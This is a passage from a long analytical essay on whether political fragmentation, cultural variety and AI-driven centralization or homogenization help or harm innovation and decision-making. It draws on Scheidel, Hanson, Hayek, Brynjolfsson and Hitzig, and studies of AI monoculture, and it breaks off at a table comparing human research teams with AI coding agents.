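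In Europe, people with expensive ideas could try another patron if one refused. The king of Portugal turned Columbus down before the Spanish monarchs paid for his voyage in 1492. The Ming emperors of China had sent much larger fleets across the Indian Ocean earlier in the century, but the voyages ended when the court lost interest, and there was no rival Chinese ruler to continue them.

In passages that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes, Scheidel says Europe's state system helped mainly because conservative forces could not coordinate well enough to suppress innovation everywhere. He doesn't think European rulers were especially keen on new ideas. David Hume similarly wrote in 1742 that small states favour learning because they limit authority as well as power.

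The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), emphasizes that Europe's scholars formed a single community despite the borders between them. They wrote to one another constantly, and a printer in Amsterdam could publish work banned in Paris. Scheidel also describes Europe as politically divided but culturally integrated. Its states were a little like Derex and Boyd's pairs, which worked apart but sometimes saw what the others had found.

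If Europe's political division had recent causes, economic growth might have produced the division instead of the other way round. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) models how states form on the real terrain of Eurasia. Small independent territories fight their neighbours and absorb the losers, and mountains and seas make conquest harder. In the model, China tends to unify and Europe tends to stay divided. Terrain alone can produce this result, and so can differences in farmland alone, because northern China has a large core of productive land from which one state can grow strong enough to conquer the rest of China.

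The model is some evidence that Europe's division came before its growth and had deep causes, but it doesn't test whether the division caused the growth. Geography could have influenced both, since the same long coastline that hindered conquerors also made trade cheap.

The division also did great harm. In the Stanford News interview *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, Scheidel grants that empires provided peace and stability, even if they tended to stifle experiment and dissent, and that Europe's fragmentation brought some 1,500 years of conflict. The Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. European states also carried their rivalry overseas, so many people who suffered from it had no share in the discoveries. War did push rulers to improve their tax systems and weapons, but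 dissenters can move abroad and printers can publish foreign books without it. If fragmentation worked mostly by making suppression difficult, as Scheidel says, a peaceful federation with free movement might keep much of the benefit.

Song China (960–1279) is an awkward case for the thesis. Under a single imperial government, the Chinese developed movable type, steered ships by compass, issued paper money and produced iron on a scale that Europe took centuries to match. Defenders of the thesis can fairly reply that the Song never controlled all of China and had to compete with powerful states to the north. But almost every inventive empire has had a dangerous neighbour, so this reply makes the thesis harder to test.

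Many divided regions did not develop rapidly, including India and mainland Southeast Asia, which were split among rival kingdoms for most of their history. *The Great Escape* (Turchin, 2020) dates the start of Europe's rapid development to 1500, when Europe had already been divided for about a thousand years. Something else must have mattered too, perhaps printing or trade across the Atlantic. Industrialization started in Britain, which had a single government, and reached the much more divided German and Italian lands later.

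Europe differed from China in religion, family structure, coal deposits and access to the Americas as well as in political unity, and historians cannot separate these causes because there was only one first industrial revolution. Scheidel tries to get round this by asking what would have had to go differently for an empire to return to Europe. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama reviews Scheidel's argument that a new empire was very unlikely once Rome had fallen. Such counterfactuals seem more reliable on whether Europe could have reunited than on how a united Europe would have developed, because an empire might have been repressive or more like Song China.

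American higher education is a smaller example of productive rivalry, and one that did not involve war. Labaree (2020), in a post that borrows the title *Escape from Rome*, argues that it came to dominate the academic world because no strong state or dominant church directed it, so colleges had to compete for students and money. Colleges that lost this competition closed. Labaree himself draws the parallel with Scheidel, and American universities also benefited from a rich and growing country, so the case illustrates Scheidel's argument but does not test it independently.

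On balance, division seems to have helped Europe, but it could not have been enough on its own. The best-supported part of the argument is the modest claim that new ideas survive more easily when no single authority can stop them everywhere.

### Selection between whole cultures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern societies have lost variety and rivalry where they matter most, in norms and markers of status. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that these are hard to vary among people who live and work together, whereas people can try songs and technologies individually and copy the ones they like. A couple who want six children in a city where everyone admires careers will find housing and schools designed for smaller families, and friends who expect them to have fewer children.

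Hanson compares such norms to the features that all members of a species share. He argues that they improve mainly through selection between groups, in which bundles of practices spread or disappear as the groups that hold them grow, attract imitators or fail. This requires many different cultures, some real pressure on them, and norms that change slowly enough for that pressure to weed out bad changes.

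Hanson holds that all of these conditions have worsened over the past few centuries. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then the world's elites came to share nearly a single culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth. Norms also change faster, often because admired activists campaign for a change, without competition between societies to test the new norms. He calls the outcome cultural drift, a gradual move away from norms that allow a society to last.

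Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have little more than two. He expects the world's population to start shrinking soon, and innovation to slow almost to a halt as it does. He estimates that humanity has a little over half a century's worth of progress left at past rates. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he said that the Amish and Mennonites, religious communities with large families, double every twenty years and could dominate the world in a few centuries. North America has about 400,000 Amish. If they kept doubling at that rate, they would outnumber today's world population in a little under 300 years.

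A world with more distinct cultures might have kept more places with large families, but fewer child deaths, easier access to contraception, and more schooling and paid work for women could explain the fall in fertility just as well. Birth rates have dropped steeply in Iran, Brazil and South Korea, whose norms differ in many other ways. The projection for the Amish also assumes that they will keep their way of life through fourteen doublings. One reader of the summary objected that they might become more liberal as they grow, or that liberal groups might split off from them.

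Hanson thinks digital minds (human-level AI or computer emulations of human brains) would solve the population problem if they could fully replace human workers. He is less sure they would stop the drift.

| | Compared with a few centuries ago | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Much lower | Unclear: cheaper communication favours a single culture, but groups may manage the change to AI differently |
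| Selection | Much weaker | Probably much stronger |
| Drift | Much faster | About as fast as now, relative to a quicker pace of change in general |

Selection would be stronger because people could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow. Unless regulation prevented it, competition would push the wages of digital minds down to subsistence, and their cultures could fail through poverty or war, as human cultures once did. Humans might instead keep digital minds under strict control, fearing that their values would differ from ours. Hanson objects that digital minds could not then form their own cultures, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work.

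All of this is speculative, and the prediction about variety may be too hopeful. Developers currently train one set of values into an AI system and run a very large number of copies. A population of digital minds made this way could start out with far less variety than human societies have now, whoever was in control.

Hanson's theory also depends on telling cultures apart, which is hard to do. A person may belong to a nation, a church, a profession and several online communities, each with its own norms. Variety may be growing if online communities count as cultures, but it has probably shrunk if only groups with their own laws, schools and marriage customs count. Without an agreed way to count cultures, nobody can measure how much variety the world has lost or how strongly selection acts on what remains.

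*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as the theory says it should. Hanson answered that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. This answer is sensible, but it changes the argument, because survival no longer makes a norm good and is only a condition for keeping the norms people already value.

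Selection between groups is also harsh, because it works by letting some groups fail, and most people in a failing group never chose the norms that ruined it. One reader of Hanson's essay asked whether digital minds could easily prevent poverty and disease in a virtual world. If they could, they would suffer less, but they would also lose much of the selection that Hanson expects to improve their norms. Letting people choose freely between societies, as MacAskill proposes, is a gentler form of selection, but it depends on people being able to recognize a better society. That is difficult if a norm's harm takes several generations to appear.

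Deliberate reform might achieve some of what selection between groups does without groups having to fail. After 1868 Japan remade its army, schools, law and industry within about a generation, copying Prussian, American and British models, as Beheim mentions in his history of Go. So linked institutions can change together without one people displacing another. But the reformers had several working models to choose from because other countries had developed separately, and they were reacting to foreign powers that had forced Japan to open its ports. They could also copy only what was visibly working at the time, so they could have missed harms that took longer to appear. Japan's birth rate, now one of the lowest in the world, may be an example.

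## Whether AI moves decisions to the centre

Japan's reformers could rebuild an army and a school system from the capital partly because they were copying institutions that anyone could visit and describe. Much of the knowledge a society needs for daily decisions is harder to collect. The economist Friedrich Hayek based the best-known argument against central planning on this difficulty, and some economists now think AI could remove much of it.

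### Hayek's knowledge argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will soon be gone. Nobody holds all of this knowledge, and the pieces people hold are incomplete, often contradict one another, and keep changing.

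Hayek argued that statistics can't give a central planner such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision. A planner therefore has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which he learns from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

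Later writers often describe local knowledge as tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it fully into words, as cyclists do when they balance. Most of Hayek's own examples are easier to put into words. Anyone can describe a half-empty ship, but the fact is useful only briefly, and nobody at headquarters thinks to ask about it. AI that reads every shipping record could find the ship long before it could learn a tacit skill.

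Hayek was writing about markets, and only part of his argument applies to governments. Local officials do know things that national officials don't. But a town council choosing school hours has no price that reflects what other towns have learned, so decentralized governments coordinate less well than Hayek's manufacturers do.

### A headquarters and its branches

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what would be left of Hayek's argument if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. They model a headquarters with two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés.

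1. The three parties agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each invests effort or money in ways that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat.
3. The cafés earn money, and the parties divide it. Each one's share is what it adds to the business, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined.

Ownership affects how hard people work. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn, because she could leave the chain and keep some of the benefit of what she has learned. If the chain owns the café, she would keep none of that benefit when she left.

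Central ownership has a different advantage. When headquarters directs both cafés together, the return on each party's effort is multiplied by λ, which is at least 1. Let α be the share of her effort's value that a manager could obtain on her own. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is then

λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do.

If the three join in a random order, one sixth is the chance that she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and one half is the chance that she arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to be better when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is certain to be better when coordination raises the return on effort by more than 60%.

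Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's problem. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and she cannot hand that knowledge over. Headquarters gains nothing from owning both cafés, because it can't run either one without its manager. Central ownership still takes away the managers' option of leaving with a café, so they put in less effort. In this version local ownership is always better, however large the benefits of coordination would otherwise be.

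AI changes the result in two ways. By learning from sales records, transcripts and traces of how experts work, it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the earlier condition applies again.

AI also lets headquarters process more information. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

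λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a hypothetical chain of 100 cafés, each manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone. If headquarters can follow 25 cafés, coordination has to multiply the return on effort by about 4.8. The required multiple falls to 2.4 if headquarters can follow 50, and to 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will make firms larger, increase the market share of the leading companies, and give local managers less freedom. Their model assumes that the parties choose the arrangement that produces the most combined value. Companies fit this assumption better than governments do, because a national government can take a power from towns or states without showing that they will benefit.

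### What has happened in companies

Some companies centralized decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. One of the founders said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make it. From 1987, Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers began deciding what each store would stock.

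Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite several long-term trends in the United States.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of retail sales and jobs at firms with a single shop | About half (1977) | About a third (2007) |
| Share of retail spending at firms with fewer than 100 employees | More than half (1982) | About a quarter (2017) |
| Share of retail sales held by the four largest firms | Under 15% (1970s) | Over 40% (2025) |
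| Ten largest companies' share of stock market value | About 19% (2010) | About 38% (2025) |

Across American private industry, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, more in sales than in number of employees.

These figures fit the prediction about concentration better than the one about local autonomy. Sales figures don't show who makes the decisions, because a large company can still leave them to its branches. The cases of Mrs. Fields and Walmart do, but both companies became well known for central control. Retail is also unusually easy to centralize, because tills record nearly everything that matters to headquarters. Most of the evidence is about older technology, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that researchers still need to test whether firms that adopt AI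 centralize their decisions.

None of this evidence is about how governments use AI. Chinese local officials became less innovative after 2013 mainly because Beijing had changed what it rewarded, though better computing might have made that change easier to enforce.

### Forces in the other direction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions that would keep decisions local. Some knowledge may be hard to record, such as what a person can read in a face, or how to handle a rare case with little data. People's preferences are also a kind of knowledge, and unusual ones are hard to predict. Even if AI made every decision, signals would take time to travel, so a rover on Mars would still have to act without waiting for instructions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. They also think local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence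 and innovation, so they don't expect centralization to increase steadily.

Communication delays hardly matter for a school system or a pension law, because neither needs to change within milliseconds. Preferences matter much more, because a town's residents may want different things from a school than the average citizen does, and no amount of computing makes the average citizen's preference right for them.

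Law can also keep decisions local, whether or not that is efficient. Competition rules can block mergers, and privacy rules can stop a company from pooling everyone's data. Licensing rules may require a human doctor or pilot. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. These limits last only as long as voters and legislators want them, but they don't depend on AI performing badly.

In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that AI could centralize organizations but argues that it could also decentralize them. He points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. If AI records what headquarters knows, the manager may no longer need headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention this possibility, but expect AI to centralize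 decisions wherever branches depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organizations used to have. He cites an experiment in which people working alone with AI matched teams working without it on an innovation task. Online platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers sophisticated tools while letting them make their own business decisions. He adds that AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why only a few would continue to control powerful AI.

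Both sides cite a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person with AI will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of centralization, since one person would make decisions that now involve hundreds. Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralization, because individuals could compete with large corporations. As with the Oklahoma ice law, they could both be right, because the answer depends on whether one counts the decision-makers inside each company or the companies themselves.

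Goldfarb's argument also applies to small governments, though he doesn't make that connection. American legislatures short on time and staff rely more on model bills from national groups, and they seem to learn less from other states' failures. AI could give a part-time legislator something like the California legislature's research staff. She could then ask how a policy worked elsewhere and adapt it to local conditions without waiting for a national group to send a bill. But a legislature would gain less independence if it had to rely on one supplier that could change the system's advice for all its users.

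How much independence small organizations gain therefore depends on the market for AI. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. An open-weight model gives a small government more control, because the developer can't change or withdraw the government's copy. Goldfarb expects competing developers and open models to limit how much power any one platform can gain.

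Three leading companies is still a very small number. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, which makes it expensive for a new company to join the leaders. So AI could give millions of people and thousands of councils more capacity to decide for themselves while a handful of firms build the systems they all depend on.

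### A simulated planner against simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) uses a computer simulation to examine whether central planning could now work. It compares a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms.

The planner gets an imperfect estimate of what people want, with an average error of about 3%. It then calculates how much every sector must produce, including what the sectors need from one another:

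output = (I − A)⁻¹ × demand

A is a table of how much of each product is needed to make every other product, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The planner also gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust production and prices over ten rounds. The meta-market adds a larger reserve supply and smoother price changes.

A separate part of the program scores each result on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. It repeats the scoring with 25 sets of weights, because people disagree about which losses matter most.

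| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every economy under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched for conditions that would make the planner lose, such as corruption or damaged transport, and found none, but the search ran for only 18 steps for each of five types of economy.

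Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence that planning is better, because the design favours the planner in several ways.

- The program assigns the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random and never lets a firm enter a new one. In a typical economy, 61 sectors have no firm at all, while the planner sets production for every sector.
- The planner uses the table of what sectors need from one another. The firms don't have to buy those inputs and can't use the table to anticipate shortages.
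- The planner tries to supply at least 94% of demand for essential goods, and shortages of those goods are one of the main things the program scores. The markets have no similar rule.
- The program sets the planner's violations of rights to zero, so no test could ever find one.

The simulation's most relevant flaw here is that it gives the planner a summary of each region's hidden local knowledge, with some error added. Hayek objected that nobody could collect such a summary, so the simulation assumes that most of the problem is already solved. It also leaves out polycentric planning, despite the title. In a polycentric system, several centres with overlapping powers make decisions, but the regions in this simulation make none.

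Regardless of these choices, the program solved the basic planning equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so opponents of planning can no longer say that the arithmetic is too hard. But a planner still needs accurate numbers, and the people who supply them may gain from distorting them. Local leaders in China, for example, distorted the results of their own trials by spending extra money on them.

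### When local knowledge stops being renewed

A centre that records what local people know today must also consider what they will know in ten years. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how good advice from AI could reduce the knowledge that a community shares.

People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works. Specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms. When people work to understand their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a software engineer who fixes a rare bug may explain the solution on a public forum. She benefits mainly from the fix, while the explanation mostly helps strangers, so she has no reason to count its full value when deciding how much effort to make. This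 is similar to the free-riding that leads governments to run too few trials.

AI in the model gives people advice about their own situation. The advice is useful, and it also removes their main reason for learning. The shared stock of general knowledge changes over time according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + s

where X is the stock now, X′ is the stock in the next period, E is what people's learning adds, and s measures how much the world changes in between. The model measures the stock by how precise people's general knowledge is.

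Suppose s is 0.1 and the stock is 5. If nobody learned anything, the stock would fall to 3.3, because old knowledge becomes less relevant. People have to add 5 units to keep it at 5. If AI advice causes them to add only 3, the stock falls to 4.4. With less general knowledge, people have even less reason to learn about their own situations, and the stock may fall again.

The long-run outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when learning becomes less valuable. If a 1% fall in its value reduces their effort by less than 4%, better AI shrinks the stock of general knowledge without making it collapse. If effort falls by more than 4%, the community can lose all its general knowledge. A community that starts with enough general knowledge can still avoid this while AI is only moderately accurate, but above a critical level of accuracy it loses it all, however much it started with. Specific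 advice is then useless too, because the model assumes that nobody can use it without general knowledge.

People are best off with AI that is accurate but not too accurate. At first, each improvement in accuracy helps them more than the resulting loss of shared knowledge harms them, but later improvements do more harm than good. The formulas for very large communities imply that, where collapse is possible, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the level that makes collapse inevitable, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error.

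The MIT Stone Center's research summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes a policy in which a government first bans AI advice temporarily, so that people rebuild the shared stock of knowledge, and then permanently limits how accurate the advice can be. The policy would be hard to defend to a patient who received worse advice as a result, and hard to enforce on models that anyone can download. In the study's model, better ways of pooling what people learn also reduce the risk of collapse and always make people better off. A government could support public forums, professional networks and open records without making anyone's AI worse.

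The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has used it to estimate how close any real community is to the threshold. Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on parts of Wikipedia after ChatGPT appeared. But the questions people stopped asking may have been mostly routine, and losing those would do the community little harm.

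In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats generations as identical and non-overlapping, and argues that adding overlap would change its stability results. Older people who pass on what they know could plausibly slow a decline. Compulsory training could also help, since it keeps people learning even when AI makes learning less rewarding.

AI may also create general knowledge. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar add this to the model, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. AI contributes most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, where it has already contributed on a large scale. A computer can't check in the same way whether a new kind of school works, so knowledge about institutions is likely to depend on people's own experience for longer.

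A central government that relies on local discovery should therefore be careful about replacing local judgment. Most new Chinese policy ideas began locally, with somebody who understood a problem well enough to think of them. A town engineer, for example, might work out why buses run late on market days. If an AI system sends her a better timetable instead, the buses improve, but she may never learn the reason, and the ministry has nothing new to pass on to other towns. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers put less effort into local learning when headquarters can take everything they know. The centre gets the knowledge that people have already built up, but may get less new knowledge each year.

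The centre could also lose knowledge by combining it badly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs by averaging their contacts' views with the output of an AI system, which in turn learns from people's beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, it learns mostly from views it has already influenced, and no fixed way of weighting people's views reliably improves on having no AI. Local systems that learn from the people who know most about a topic do improve accuracy, but replacing them with one global system reduces it on at least one topic.

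If a national system gives a fishing town more weight than a farming town on every topic, it will be better informed about fish and worse informed about crops. A capable AI could instead learn to trust fishers about fish and farmers about crops, so this result is a stronger argument against using the same weights for every topic than against all national systems.

### From economic to political centralization

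Economic centralization happens when business decisions move to fewer people, and political centralization happens when government decisions do. One can occur without the other. Managers at Walmart's headquarters can decide what every store in America sells while the fifty states go on making different laws. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think one can lead to the other, and they describe three links.

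Large companies have more money and more reason to lobby. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research which found that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organized groups more closely than those of average citizens. Companies that run AI systems may also influence what people read, because people increasingly use these systems to find and summarize information. Over time, people may invest less in education if AI makes some skills less valuable, and a less educated public may participate less in politics.

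The link through lobbying has the most evidence, but influencing government is different from centralizing it. A company may want one national rule because it is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, or it may prefer to bargain with states one at a time. ALEC influenced many states without taking away their powers. The links through information and education are more speculative, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the effect on civic life an open question. They also say that the political danger depends less on centralization than on whether the people in charge are accountable.

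Goldfarb doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about planned economies. If it did, he says, the possibility of decentralization would equally suggest a new era of democratic capitalism. His objection seems right for governments too. The model can explain why a café chain would want to run its branches from headquarters, but a national government that gains the same ability still needs the legal power to use it and voters who will accept it.

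### Facts that nobody knows yet

Hayek later made another argument for decentralization, which AI affects less. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he said that competition would be very wasteful if somebody already knew all the relevant facts. He valued it because it uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown. His 1945 essay was mostly about using knowledge that people already have, and AI may well help a centre collect and use more of that. But even a café chain with perfect sales records has no data on a dish that nobody has cooked.

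The planning simulation leaves this problem out. Its planner distributes a fixed list of products, and innovation appears only as a penalty in the score, so neither the planner nor any firm can invent anything. Even a perfectly fair version of the contest would show only whether the planner or the firms are better at supplying existing goods.

Better central calculation therefore weakens one argument for decentralization, but does not by itself supply untried alternatives. A centre could deliberately try some, as Beijing did with its pilots, and AI could suggest many more than officials would think of. But testing a suggestion would still mean giving up a working arrangement in at least one place.

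## Whether shared AI models make people and institutions alike

Thousands of towns may become more alike if they ask the same AI system for advice, even if none of them gives up any power to a central government.

### Why different people get similar answers

Developers build language models, the systems behind chatbots, by training them to predict text. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the major companies use huge, overlapping collections of text from the internet, so their models learn many of the same associations between words. Developers then tune each model to give answers people like. Typically, they ask people to rate answers, train a second program (a reward model) to predict the ratings, and adjust the language model until its answers score well.

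Tuning can narrow the range of answers when several are equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating much less closely among answers that were similar in quality or that people disagreed about. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any score looks less accurate when the things it ranks barely differ. Still, if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, a language model trained on those scores will learn to favour that answer.

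Jiang and colleagues also suspect that some models learn from text that other models wrote. Companies keep training details private, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause matters.

The effect on society also depends on how many people rely on the same models. USC Dornsife reports researchers' concern that a few systems now influence billions of interactions a day. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes an opinion paper in which USC computer scientists and psychologists argue that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt.

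### How better advice can make a group worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, so their choices and errors coincide. People often compare it to planting one variety of a crop, which a single disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

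In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from an algorithm. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Firms that rank candidates themselves make independent mistakes, while firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

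Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary, and the rankings have the following accuracy.

| Place given to the excellent candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own ranking | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| The algorithm's ranking | 60% | 16% | 24% |

If each ranking is equally likely to put the two ordinary candidates in either order, a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate is as follows.

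| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 40% | 37% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 47% | 38% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 38% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, down from the 40% it would have had if both had ranked candidates separately. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 80% to 76%. When the firms rank separately, the one that hires second may notice a candidate the first one missed, but if they share a ranking that puts the excellent candidate last, neither hires her.

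Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly general conditions, some algorithm will have this effect no matter how accurate the firms' own evaluators are. But a good enough algorithm benefits everyone. In the example, both firms would gain from sharing a ranking that put the excellent candidate in the top two more than 80% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

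Unlike these firms, which can't hire the same person, two towns can adopt the same policy. Suppose a town picks a policy that works 50% of the time on its own and 60% of the time by following an AI adviser. If two towns never learn from each other, both should follow the AI. If they compare results and copy successes, their chance of finding a working policy is 75% when each decides on its own, but only 60% when both follow the AI, because they try the same thing. The chance is highest, at 80%, when one town follows the AI and the other decides on its own.

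Societies that are good at copying what works therefore lose the most from sharing an adviser. American states and cities often fail to copy what works, so they would lose less, and better advice might easily outweigh the loss.

### How alike the models are

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers then converted the answers into lists of numbers and compared the lists, so that answers with similar meanings scored close to 1. Answers to different questions, paired at random, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

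When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they will score as more similar than answers to different questions even if their ideas differ. For a fairer comparison, they used pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, so the middle row has two figures.

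| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas | 20% or 32% |
| Same question, whatever the ideas | 61% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a setting meant to make answers more varied. Models converge by this stricter standard, but much less than the comparison with different questions suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

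The two groups also disagree about how varied models' metaphors for time are. When 25 models each wrote 50 of these metaphors, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in a plot of the answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues read the metaphors from 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, and the rest included fires, trains, glaciers and pickpockets. So the answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

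People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be no more repetitive than people are. Neither study has human answers to check this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received, so they did not use them.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on standard tests of verbal creativity. Dolan reports that answers from 22 chatbots were significantly more alike than answers from 102 people, although a typical chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pooled earlier studies, likewise found no significant difference in average creativity between AI and people working without it. A user who sees one good answer therefore has no reason to suspect that other users are getting much the same answer.

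### Whether people who use AI become more alike

Experiments on writing and brainstorming before 2025 suggested that similar AI suggestions often lead to similar work, even though people can edit, combine or reject them. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 estimates from 19 studies of how much more alike ideas, texts or designs were among people working with AI than among people working without it.

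AI users' work was more alike, but the effect was small. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, one from AI users would show more similarity than one from non-users about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The result held up in several checks, and publication bias did not explain it.

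The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when the task was more open-ended, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This is a bad sign for policy advice, because a council that consults an AI system usually has a defined problem to solve.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that, outside the laboratory, essays and artworks became slightly less varied after AI tools became common. In a few studies, people who had used AI continued to produce more similar ideas in later tasks without it. If this finding is correct, an organization that stopped using AI would not immediately regain its earlier variety. Dolan notes that both results are tentative because they rest on small groups of studies.

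### Twenty analysts or one analyst twenty times

AI agents can now carry out a whole research project, from the plan to the conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this narrows the range of research. It used the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with identical data. Those teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

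Alizadeh and colleagues had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do the task 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams picked at random. They recorded which of 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include, went into each statistical model. The overlap between two models is the number of choices found in both divided by the number found in at least one.

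| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
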